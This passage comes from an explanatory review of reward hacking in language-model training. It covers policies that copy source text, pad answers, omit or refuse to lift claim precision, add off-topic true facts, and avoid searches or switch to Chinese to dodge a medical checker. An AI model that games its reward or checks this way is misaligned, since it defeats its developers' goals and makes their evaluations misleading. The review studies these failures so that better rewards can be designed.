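The experiment also casts some doubt on careless checking as an explanation for the earlier news results. The newly trained labelers rated the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles at 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases where the first three sentences scored much higher. In 13, the human-written summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. Careful readers could therefore have good reasons to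 prefer the copied text. But these labelers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, so careless checking remains a plausible explanation there. The two Reddit results aren't fully comparable, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered the dataset for quality.

### Longer summaries, partly better ones

The policies learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a labeler's choice from which systems wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised summarizer.

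Most of the improvement remained after the correction for length, and some of what the correction removed may also have been real, because a longer summary can include more important content. When labelers rated separate qualities, the policies improved most at covering the post's important information, which an entailment reward does not measure.

The reward model favoured length more than people did. Labelers edited existing summaries to improve them, and other labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model chose the edited version 89.2% of the time and people chose it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model chose the edited version 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people.

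In other tests, the reward models handled a problem that early entailment models could not. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, leaving nearly all the words unchanged, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time.

Adding filler to a summary raised its score with some reward models. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one only about a quarter of the time. The preference for the question probably came from the data, since about two thirds of the posts were about relationships and many of those do ask for advice. The larger model did worse when the filler was repetition. It scored the post's title written twice above the single title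 42% of the time, compared with only 15% for the smaller model.

### Rising reward and falling preference

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing a policy more strongly against an earlier version of the smaller reward model. They trained several policies with different KL penalties and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. With a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

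The most heavily trained policy wrote in a strange style. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Every summary the paper prints from this policy ends with a plea such as "pls halp". These pleas resemble the added question that a later version of the same small reward model overrated, so the filler test may have partly predicted them. None of the tests predicted the misspellings or insults.

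Mapping this decline in detail would take a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labelers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The change in the gold score followed these formulas:

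best-of-n selection: change = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: change = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce it. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

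Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train on them for longer before the gold score declined. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier, without improving the gold score it reached at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

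They also show that simple random errors can't produce the decline. If the reward were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward but would never fall. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. Spurious correlates like copying and length fit this description well.

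Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

improvement ∝ √min(ln M, K)

Once the model's distance from its starting point, K, exceeds roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further can't help because the data contain too little information about which answers are best. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles this limit but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

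Both studies treat the gold model's choices as correct, apart from random noise in some of Aouad and colleagues' experiments. They measure how well a reward model learns its labelers' preferences, so they can't detect a shortcut that the labelers take. A gold model trained on Ziegler and colleagues' labels would have scored copying as an improvement.

### How much of the reward is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length could account for nearly all of the gain in reward on general question answering. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences derived from users' votes. RLCD contains conversations with better and worse replies that a language model was prompted to write.

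To isolate the effect of length, they sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group. If training only made answers longer, the total reward would rise but the reward within each group would not. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, any answer of 117 tokens scores 0.75, regardless of its content. The win rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning, and a panel of prompted language models judged the comparisons.

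| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| Win rate, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate, length-only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
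| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, 98% of the reward gain came from the shift to longer answers. Some of that gain may not have been reward hacking, because the method counts any useful information in the extra words as an effect of length. The more damaging result is that a reward based only on length matched the learned reward to within two points in all three settings. The win rates therefore provide no evidence that the learned reward taught the policy anything more valuable than writing longer answers.

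Even if the judges preferred long answers, that can't fully explain the improvement. Policies trained on length alone did better than picking the longest of eight answers from the original model, even on WebGPT and RLCD, where the policies' answers were shorter than the ones picked. Without a KL penalty, the policies also did worse on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive content. No people rated the results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was real.

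The reward models favoured length far more than the data did. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model learned each training pair. The model scored the two answers almost equally in most pairs. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it learned confidently, and the shorter answer had won in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong. Length was apparently easy to learn and the labelers' other reasons were not, so a slight preference for length in the labels became a strong one in the reward.

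Length accounted for much less of the improvement in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. They measured human preference instead of reward, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The strict length limit and more consistent labels probably explain part of the difference.

### Why faithfulness and preference rewards disagree about length

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of reward push length in opposite directions. Suppose a summarizer adds one sentence. Its useful content is worth v to the evaluator. With probability p it contains an unsupported claim, which the evaluator notices with probability s and penalizes by c. The expected change in the score is:

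change = v − p × s × c

A faithfulness scorer gives no credit for useful content, so adding a sentence to a summary can only lower its score, unless the score is an average and the sentence is filler that raises it. People comparing summaries do value useful content, and they may miss many errors because checking claims takes effort. Suppose the useful content in an added sentence is worth 1 point, one such sentence in ten contains an error, and raters notice half of the errors and deduct 5 points for each one they notice. Adding a sentence then raises the score by 0.75 points on average. If raters noticed every error and deducted 15 points for each, it would lower the score by 0.5 points on average.

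These numbers are invented, but they show that preference rewards don't have to favour longer text. Whether they do depends on what the evaluators value and how carefully they check. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, length could vary little because the policy lost reward unless it ended its summary with a line break between 55 and 75 tokens. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model still favoured wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them.

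Unlike a change in length, copying from the source can raise both faithfulness and preference rewards. A copied sentence is usually supported by the source, reads well, and is quick for a labeler to verify. The forecast about copying was therefore more likely than the forecast about length to carry over to preference rewards.

### Three ways a reward goes wrong

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) divides the causes of reward gaming into three groups: systematic errors by annotators, spurious correlations that occur naturally in the data, and outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

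They demonstrate annotation errors with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The policy receives the first part of a completed 9-by-9 grid and must write the rest. A reward model learns to recognize valid grids from a million examples, half of them labelled valid. The examples include 500 invalid grids mislabelled as valid. All 500 end in 7, and no other example does.

The reward model was right on 99.3% of new examples drawn from the same data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tried. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers ending in 7 rose to around 85%. The average reward rose above 0.8, although fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model that imitated the examples labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. Wrong labels on 0.05% of the examples did little harm when the model learned by imitation,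 but serious harm when it learned by reinforcement.

Their example of a natural correlation comes from translation. Annotators had marked errors in translations from Chinese, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data happened to fall outside the marked errors. The annotators were right not to mark those ellipses, but a policy trained on a reward learned from their annotations put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations.

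Pang and colleagues trained a summarizer with a faithfulness classifier as the reward. The classifier was 79% accurate, but its training data had no summaries shorter than 7 tokens. After training, more than 90% of the summarizer's outputs had at most 2 tokens, much shorter than any the classifier was trained on. A source can technically support such a short summary, so even a perfect faithfulness classifier might have accepted it, and the real mistake was to use faithfulness as the only goal.

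Most of the earlier failures fit one of these groups. Labelers who accept copied text without reading it make annotation errors. In Singhal and colleagues' data, length is mainly a natural correlation, since longer answers won somewhat more often. The slang in the overtrained Reddit summaries was probably unlike anything the reward model had seen. Copying can involve both annotation error and natural correlation, because copied text also tends to be more accurate.

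These causes need different remedies. When a policy starts producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, developers can ask people to judge the new outputs and retrain the reward model. Pang and colleagues recommend this if there is money for enough rounds of labelling. Ziegler and colleagues did it throughout training and still got a policy that copied, because fresh labels from the same people repeat the same errors. Fixing those errors required better instructions and supervision. Natural correlations are harder to remove because a feature can mislead even when every label is correct.

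### Length and style in newer models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. It describes policies that pad their answers with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. The empty phrases resemble the filler that raised faithfulness scores, although a policy can also earn reward for them just because they make the answer longer.

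Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to their starting point, relied more on length. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise argues that removing one bias shifts training pressure elsewhere.

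*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats word overlap with the prompt as a possible bias in reward models, alongside length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. It measures overlap as the share of an answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt. When the prompt contains a document to summarize, this share is almost the same as coverage, so a reward model with this bias would favour copying for the same reason the early faithfulness scorers did.

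### Sources that contradict what the model has learned

Preference training can also make a model less faithful without making it write longer answers or copy more. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how models summarize documents whose claims conflict with the models' training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, but one makes a claim that models tend to accept and the other makes a conflicting claim. The faithfulness gap is the share of faithful summaries for the accepted claims minus the share for the conflicting ones. A summary that reports the claim and adds a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful.

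All 22 models tested had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. For some open models, the tests also covered versions saved between training stages. The next table gives the gap in percentage points after supervised training and after the DPO stage that followed.

| Model | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 | 31.2 |
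| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The errors also became harder to notice. On documents containing misinformation or social bias, the share of summaries in which the larger Tulu model reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% before DPO to 46.9% after it. Visible hedging, such as replacing the source's "confirmed" with "claims", rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs taught the models to summarise harmful claims less faithfully, because a faithful summary of such a claim can look worse to someone who wants harmless answers. Their evidence is mixed. The Tulu 3 reward model preferred the faithful summary in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics but in only 78.6% on safety topics, so the training signal was weakest where the models were least faithful. The reward model still favoured faithful summaries overall, and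 a different way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result. In a separate training run without safety data, faithfulness on safety topics after DPO improved by 7.5 points, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2.

Changing the preferences had a larger effect. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting sources were preferred, and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7. This is evidence that the preferences matter, but it doesn't show whether DPO is worse than other methods on the same data. A language model did the grading, although it agreed closely with human annotators.

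This problem was partly predictable from GPT-4o-mini's bias toward claims that matched its own knowledge, although the Tulu and OLMo models probably acquired their bias differently, from their preference data. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) found a related weakness in models that read both images and text. After training with DPO or either of two similar methods, a model's preference for one answer over another depended little on how much of the input it could see, and this insensitivity was strongly associated with hallucination.

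Silent reversals may be less common with ordinary documents than with Zahraei and colleagues' templates, which presented each claim as the conclusion of a large study. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. With a plain request for a summary, the models were still unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by making the claims sound less certain.

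## Rewards for the share of correct claims

Preference rewards tend to produce longer answers, which have more room for false statements. Developers who want accurate answers can instead base the reward on a program that splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one and returns the share it accepts. This share, called claim precision, doesn't rise just because an answer is longer. But like the faithfulness scorers, it doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

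### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed an influential version of this method. They had language models write biographies and split each one into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is:

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit to score, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. When people checked the claims, ChatGPT's biographies had a claim precision of 58.3%. The claims were checked against an encyclopedia instead of a single document, but the calculation is the same for a summary and its article.

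Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model retrieves passages and judges each claim. With the best checker for each system, the automatic averages came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. Verdicts on single claims were less reliable. ChatGPT, for example, erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims when it was the checker. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many biographies, but a policy in training is rewarded for each answer separately.

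### Why a ratio rewards omission

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which eight have a 0.95 chance of acceptance and two have a 0.5 chance. The expected score is (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.86. Removing the two doubtful claims raises it to 0.95, but also removes one correct claim on average.

Dropping a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of acceptance is below the average of the others. Leaving out a claim with a 0.5 chance of being right may well improve the answer, since many readers would rather not be told it. But dropping a claim with a 0.9 chance of being right also raises the expected score if the others have a 0.95 chance. An answer that makes only the claim most likely to be accepted has the highest expected score.

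Some developers give a reward only if every claim passes. This strengthens the incentive to make fewer claims, because each added claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. Failing a whole summary over one error favors short summaries for the same reason.

When Min and colleagues introduced the score, they warned that a model can raise it by stating fewer facts or by declining to answer, since the score leaves out refusals. They also found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, so stopping sooner would also raise the score. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

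### Trivial and repeated claims

Claim precision is an average, so trivially true claims can dilute errors, as filler sentences do in a faithfulness score. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that gets a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2 to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies. They scored the biographies using FActScore, with and without their own filter, Core.

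| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 scored far higher with biographies that said almost nothing of substance than Mistral did with ordinary ones. GPT-2 scored lower when it used repetition instead, perhaps because a model first has to produce at least one true fact about a person to repeat.

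Core runs after the text is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It estimates how probable each claim is, given statements that hold for nearly any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists". A claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another, and sends only those to the checker.

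In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

These tests show that such text scores well and that a model can easily learn to write it from examples, but they don't show that reinforcement learning would find it without those examples. Core also still rewards omitting claims, because a biography with only one claim scores 100% if that claim is informative and correct.

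### Fewer claims after training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train two models on the all-or-nothing version, which gave an answer to a long-form question 1 point if the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted every claim. They expected this reward to encourage short answers, so they subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers with little information.

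The table shows results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training. The questions in FACTS Grounding are about a supplied document, while the other two tests rely on the model's own knowledge. The last two columns give the number of claims multiplied by the share that passed or failed.

| Test | Claims per answer | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
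| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6 → 92.6 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7 → 52.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9 → 96.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Precision rose on all three tests, but the loss of correct claims varied a great deal. On the FActScore biographies, the policy dropped about two correct claims and nine false ones, a trade most readers would accept. On LongFact, it dropped more than nine correct claims to avoid two false ones. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, checked the claims on these two tests, so the gains in precision aren't just an effect of optimizing for the training judge. On FACTS Grounding, the training judge also did the evaluation.

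The policy also learned to refuse about 30% of the biography questions. A refusal contains no claims, so Wang and colleagues counted it as a fully correct answer.

Two other rewards were meant to keep the answers informative. In the first, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the original answers contained so many false statements that the judge still preferred the short answers. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, which made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

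The loss of content depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 14 billion parameters using FActScore as the reward. When training started from a fine-tuned model, precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, rose from 0.532 to 0.647, but recall, a measure of how much relevant information the answers contain, fell from 0.503 to 0.472. A judge preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the starting model's 29.6% of the time. When training started from a pretrained model, recall fell on LongWiki but rose slightly on LongFact, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.7% of the time.

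Li and colleagues did better by rewarding recall directly. They sampled eight answers to each question from the pretrained model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones. They then rewarded the policy for covering the checklist and for making claims that a small classifier labeled true. The next table shows LongWiki results for policies trained from the pretrained model.

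| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Classifier only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.681 | 0.552 |

Only the combination improved both measures. The checklist contains only information that the pretrained model could already generate, so this reward mainly trains the policy to output information it already has.

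### Correct claims about something else

A policy can also keep its answers long and fill them with safe claims that don't address the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) saw this in early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their policy replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were hard to find, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Core's basic filter probably wouldn't have removed these facts, since they are neither trivial nor repetitive, though Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that accounts for relevance.

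Chen and colleagues designed a reward with three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the checker accepts. The first term is claim precision with 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

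They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of careful reasoning and then trained it with GRPO using different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six question sets. The win rate is against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
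| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues write that training only for factuality taught the model to give much shorter, less detailed answers. The precision-only run in the table doesn't show this. The total number of claims fell by about 12%, but the number of supported claims rose. The reason may be the 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With it, a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while thirty correct claims out of thirty score 0.97, which removes the incentive to cut an answer down to one safe sentence.

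The win rate still fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less relevant content. Adding the detail term made the problem worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but the policy had inflated them with general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who watched only these two measures would have chosen this policy, which had the lowest win rate in the table.

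Adding the relevance term fixed most of this and lowered precision by less than 2 points. Chen and colleagues chose the version with the relevance term but without the detail term as their main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. Training on fixed pairs of answers with direct preference optimization gave nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

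The evaluation is partly independent of the training. The relevance reward came from the starting model, not GPT-4o, and different models extracted and checked the claims in training and evaluation. But both used versions of the same claim-checking method, VeriScore, and no people rated the answers. GPT-4o may also have favored longer text, although the policy with the lowest win rate made more supported claims than the main model.

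### Four checkers for medical answers

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a model that can search medical literature before it answers. They kept the model and the reward formula the same and changed only the checker. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = base × (1 + c) + format penalty

The base reward depends on how well the answer matches a reference, plus a small score for length that stops rising at 80 characters. It is multiplied by 1 + c, where c is the average of the checker's scores for the answer's claims. A claim scores +1 if the retrieved passages support it, 0 if it is neutral and −1.5 if they contradict it, and each score is multiplied by the checker's confidence. With one supported claim at full confidence, the multiplier is 2. Adding a neutral claim lowers it to 1.5, and adding a contradicted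 claim instead, also at full confidence, lowers it to 0.75. This creates a strong incentive to omit claims that the passages may not support.

One checker was Meditron, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters, which chose a label by comparing the probabilities it assigned to each. Another was a small classifier fine-tuned on MedNLI, a set of entailment examples from clinical notes. A third used GPT-4o-mini to extract claims and Meditron to label them, and the fourth used GPT-4o-mini for both steps.

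With GPT-4o-mini as the full checker, the policy learned one shortcut after another. The table shows what Ji and colleagues observed at each stage and how they responded.

| Observed behavior | Response |
|---|---|
| Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty for answers under 50 characters |
| Length recovered to 216, but 98% of samples made no searches | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
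| 96.6% of samples searched, but length fell to 141 | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by the question's difficulty |
| 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Instruction to answer in English |

Shortening the answers helped because fewer claims mean fewer contradictions. Skipping the search may also have helped, because an answer can't contradict passages that the policy never retrieved. Ji and colleagues suggest that Chinese answers also avoided contradictions, because the checker's prompt was written for English. The instruction removed the Chinese answers after retraining, and the final policy did about as well as the one trained with the small classifier. But it had taken four rounds of repairs, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that there may be shortcuts they didn't find.

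They describe each countermeasure as exposing the next shortcut, but their training curves suggest that the later shortcuts didn't depend on the countermeasures. In a run without countermeasures, answers became shorter around step 60, searches dropped around step 110, and text in other languages appeared around step 140. Each countermeasure had blocked one of these behaviors without removing the incentive behind all of them.

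### Which of these exploits were predictable

The shortening was predictable from the scorer literature. Neither FactCC nor DAE could detect omissions, summarizers trained on entailment scores had already produced shorter summaries, and Min and colleagues had warned that claim precision also misses omissions. The pressure was toward shorter outputs, as predicted, but Chen and colleagues' precision-only run shows that a small change in the formula can alter the result.

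Irrelevant answers were harder to predict from the literature. The filler tests and Core had shown that safe, empty sentences raise an average score. Chen and colleagues' policy also used safe sentences, but theirs were informative and off the subject. A developer who had guarded only against trivial or repeated claims could have missed them.

The failures of faithfulness scorers didn't predict search avoidance or the switch to Chinese. Researchers usually test a scorer on sources and texts they supply, so they can't see what happens when the policy decides whether to fetch a source. They also rarely vary the language. The switch depended on the policy as well as the checker. Qwen2.5 already wrote fluent Chinese, and Ji and colleagues didn't see the same behavior with Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B. A developer could have predicted in general terms that training would produce text unlike anything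 in the scorer's tests, but wouldn't have known from this to count searches or check the language.

### Accuracy and the checker's verdicts in training

Ji and colleagues argue that the distribution of a checker's verdicts on the policy's own answers matters more than its accuracy on a held-out test. Their best evidence is the Meditron checker, which labeled over 97% of claims neutral. Neutral claims counted as 0, so c was close to zero for every answer and gave GRPO almost no basis for distinguishing between answers. Yet a fine-tuned version of the same model had reached 81.2% accuracy on entailment examples, close to the small classifier's 84.1%.

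Part of this failure arose because the system had cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, which left only one or two sentences of evidence. With so little evidence, "neutral" may often have been the right answer. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims that Meditron accepted from 0% to 35.7%. Ji and colleagues report that, given the same pairs of claim and evidence, the classifier accepted many of the claims, so it may have been more useful, more lenient or both.

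They also argue that a checker that accepts a moderate share of claims trains a better policy than one that accepts most claims. The next table gives each policy's BERTScore, which measures how similar its answers are in meaning to physician-written references. The untrained model scored 0.538.

| Checker used in training | Claims accepted (%) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 0 | 0.599 |
| Small classifier | 54.0 | 0.600 |
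| GPT-4o-mini and Meditron | 75.8 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1 | 0.591 |

The classifier beat GPT-4o-mini by only 0.009, with one training run per checker, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a gap this small could be noise. The Meditron result is a bigger problem, because Meditron's verdicts carried almost no information, yet the policy trained with it scored within 0.001 of the best. Ji and colleagues credit the checking step, which made the policy answer in a consistent format regardless of the verdicts. If so, answer quality in this experiment depended little on the checker's verdicts.

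Two more comparisons suggest that the noise is considerable. In one run, Ji and colleagues kept the checking step but gave its verdicts no weight in the reward. That should be nearly equivalent to training with Meditron, yet the policy scored 0.576, while a Meditron run with similar limits on searches and checks scored 0.605. They also predicted that giving the checker more weight would steadily lower quality with GPT-4o-mini and make little difference with the classifier. Instead, both policies did best at the standard weight. At double that weight, the policy trained with the classifier fell to 0.545, below the 0.584 scored by the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini.

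A high acceptance rate also didn't reliably lead to hacking. When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same classifier, the acceptance rate was 85.3%, about as high as GPT-4o-mini's with the larger model, but the policy didn't go through the same sequence of exploits. The classifier didn't always prevent search avoidance either, since the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with it made no searches on one additional test set of 85 questions.

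The acceptance rates are hard to interpret. The paper attributes them to the classifier itself in one place and to GPT-4o-mini in another. It also gives a rate of 54.0% for a policy trained with the classifier, but lists 80.1% in a separate comparison.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that a checker needs to give different scores to different answers to the same question, and that its accuracy on held-out data doesn't show whether it will. Developers can test this before training, with little compute, by sampling several answers per question from the policy and comparing the checker's scores. The policy can't learn unless the scores differ, but scores that differ can still reward the wrong thing, as they did when GPT-4o-mini's verdicts favored shorter answers.

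## Answers trained on a sentence checker

The failures of FactCC and DAE predict copying more clearly than any other exploit, but the experiments on claim precision didn't measure it. Pham, Vu and colleagues measured it in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (October 2026). They trained language models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using a modern sentence checker as the reward, and tracked how much of each answer was copied word for word from the passages.

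### The task and the reward

For each question, the policy receives one to five passages and writes an answer, usually a few sentences long. The prompt contains instructions to use its own words, to use only information from the passages, and to say so if the passages don't contain the answer. Copying therefore violates the instructions, but the reward doesn't penalize it.

Pham and colleagues trained four models: Qwen3.5 with 9 and 4 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. The 3,689 training questions came from ASQA, whose factual questions often have several correct answers, and RAGTruth, a set of everyday questions. The researchers tested the trained models on new questions from both sets and on three sets not used in training: ClapNQ, ELI5 (Reddit requests for simple explanations) and ExpertQA (questions written by experts). This gave 20 combinations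 of model and question set.

The reward came from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the MiniCheck checker that overrated filler in summaries. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes training data designed to make word matching less useful. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then a document containing the information from both. Leaving out one of the sentences produced a document that no longer supported the claim. FactCC's training data had no such examples, so shared words alone should be less likely to earn a high score from a MiniCheck model. The model gives each sentence a separate probability of being supported by the source. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as supported at 0.5 or above, and the reward was the share of supported sentences in the answer.

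They measured copying by copy share, the fraction of an answer's words that fall in runs of at least five words that also appear verbatim in the passages. Unlike coverage, copy share ignores single shared words and short phrases. A sentence counts as copied if its own copy share is at least half, and as "authored" otherwise.

### Why copying raises the reward

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. The checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, so it accepts n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a sentences in total. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share of sentences (n_c / n), gives the reward R:

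R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

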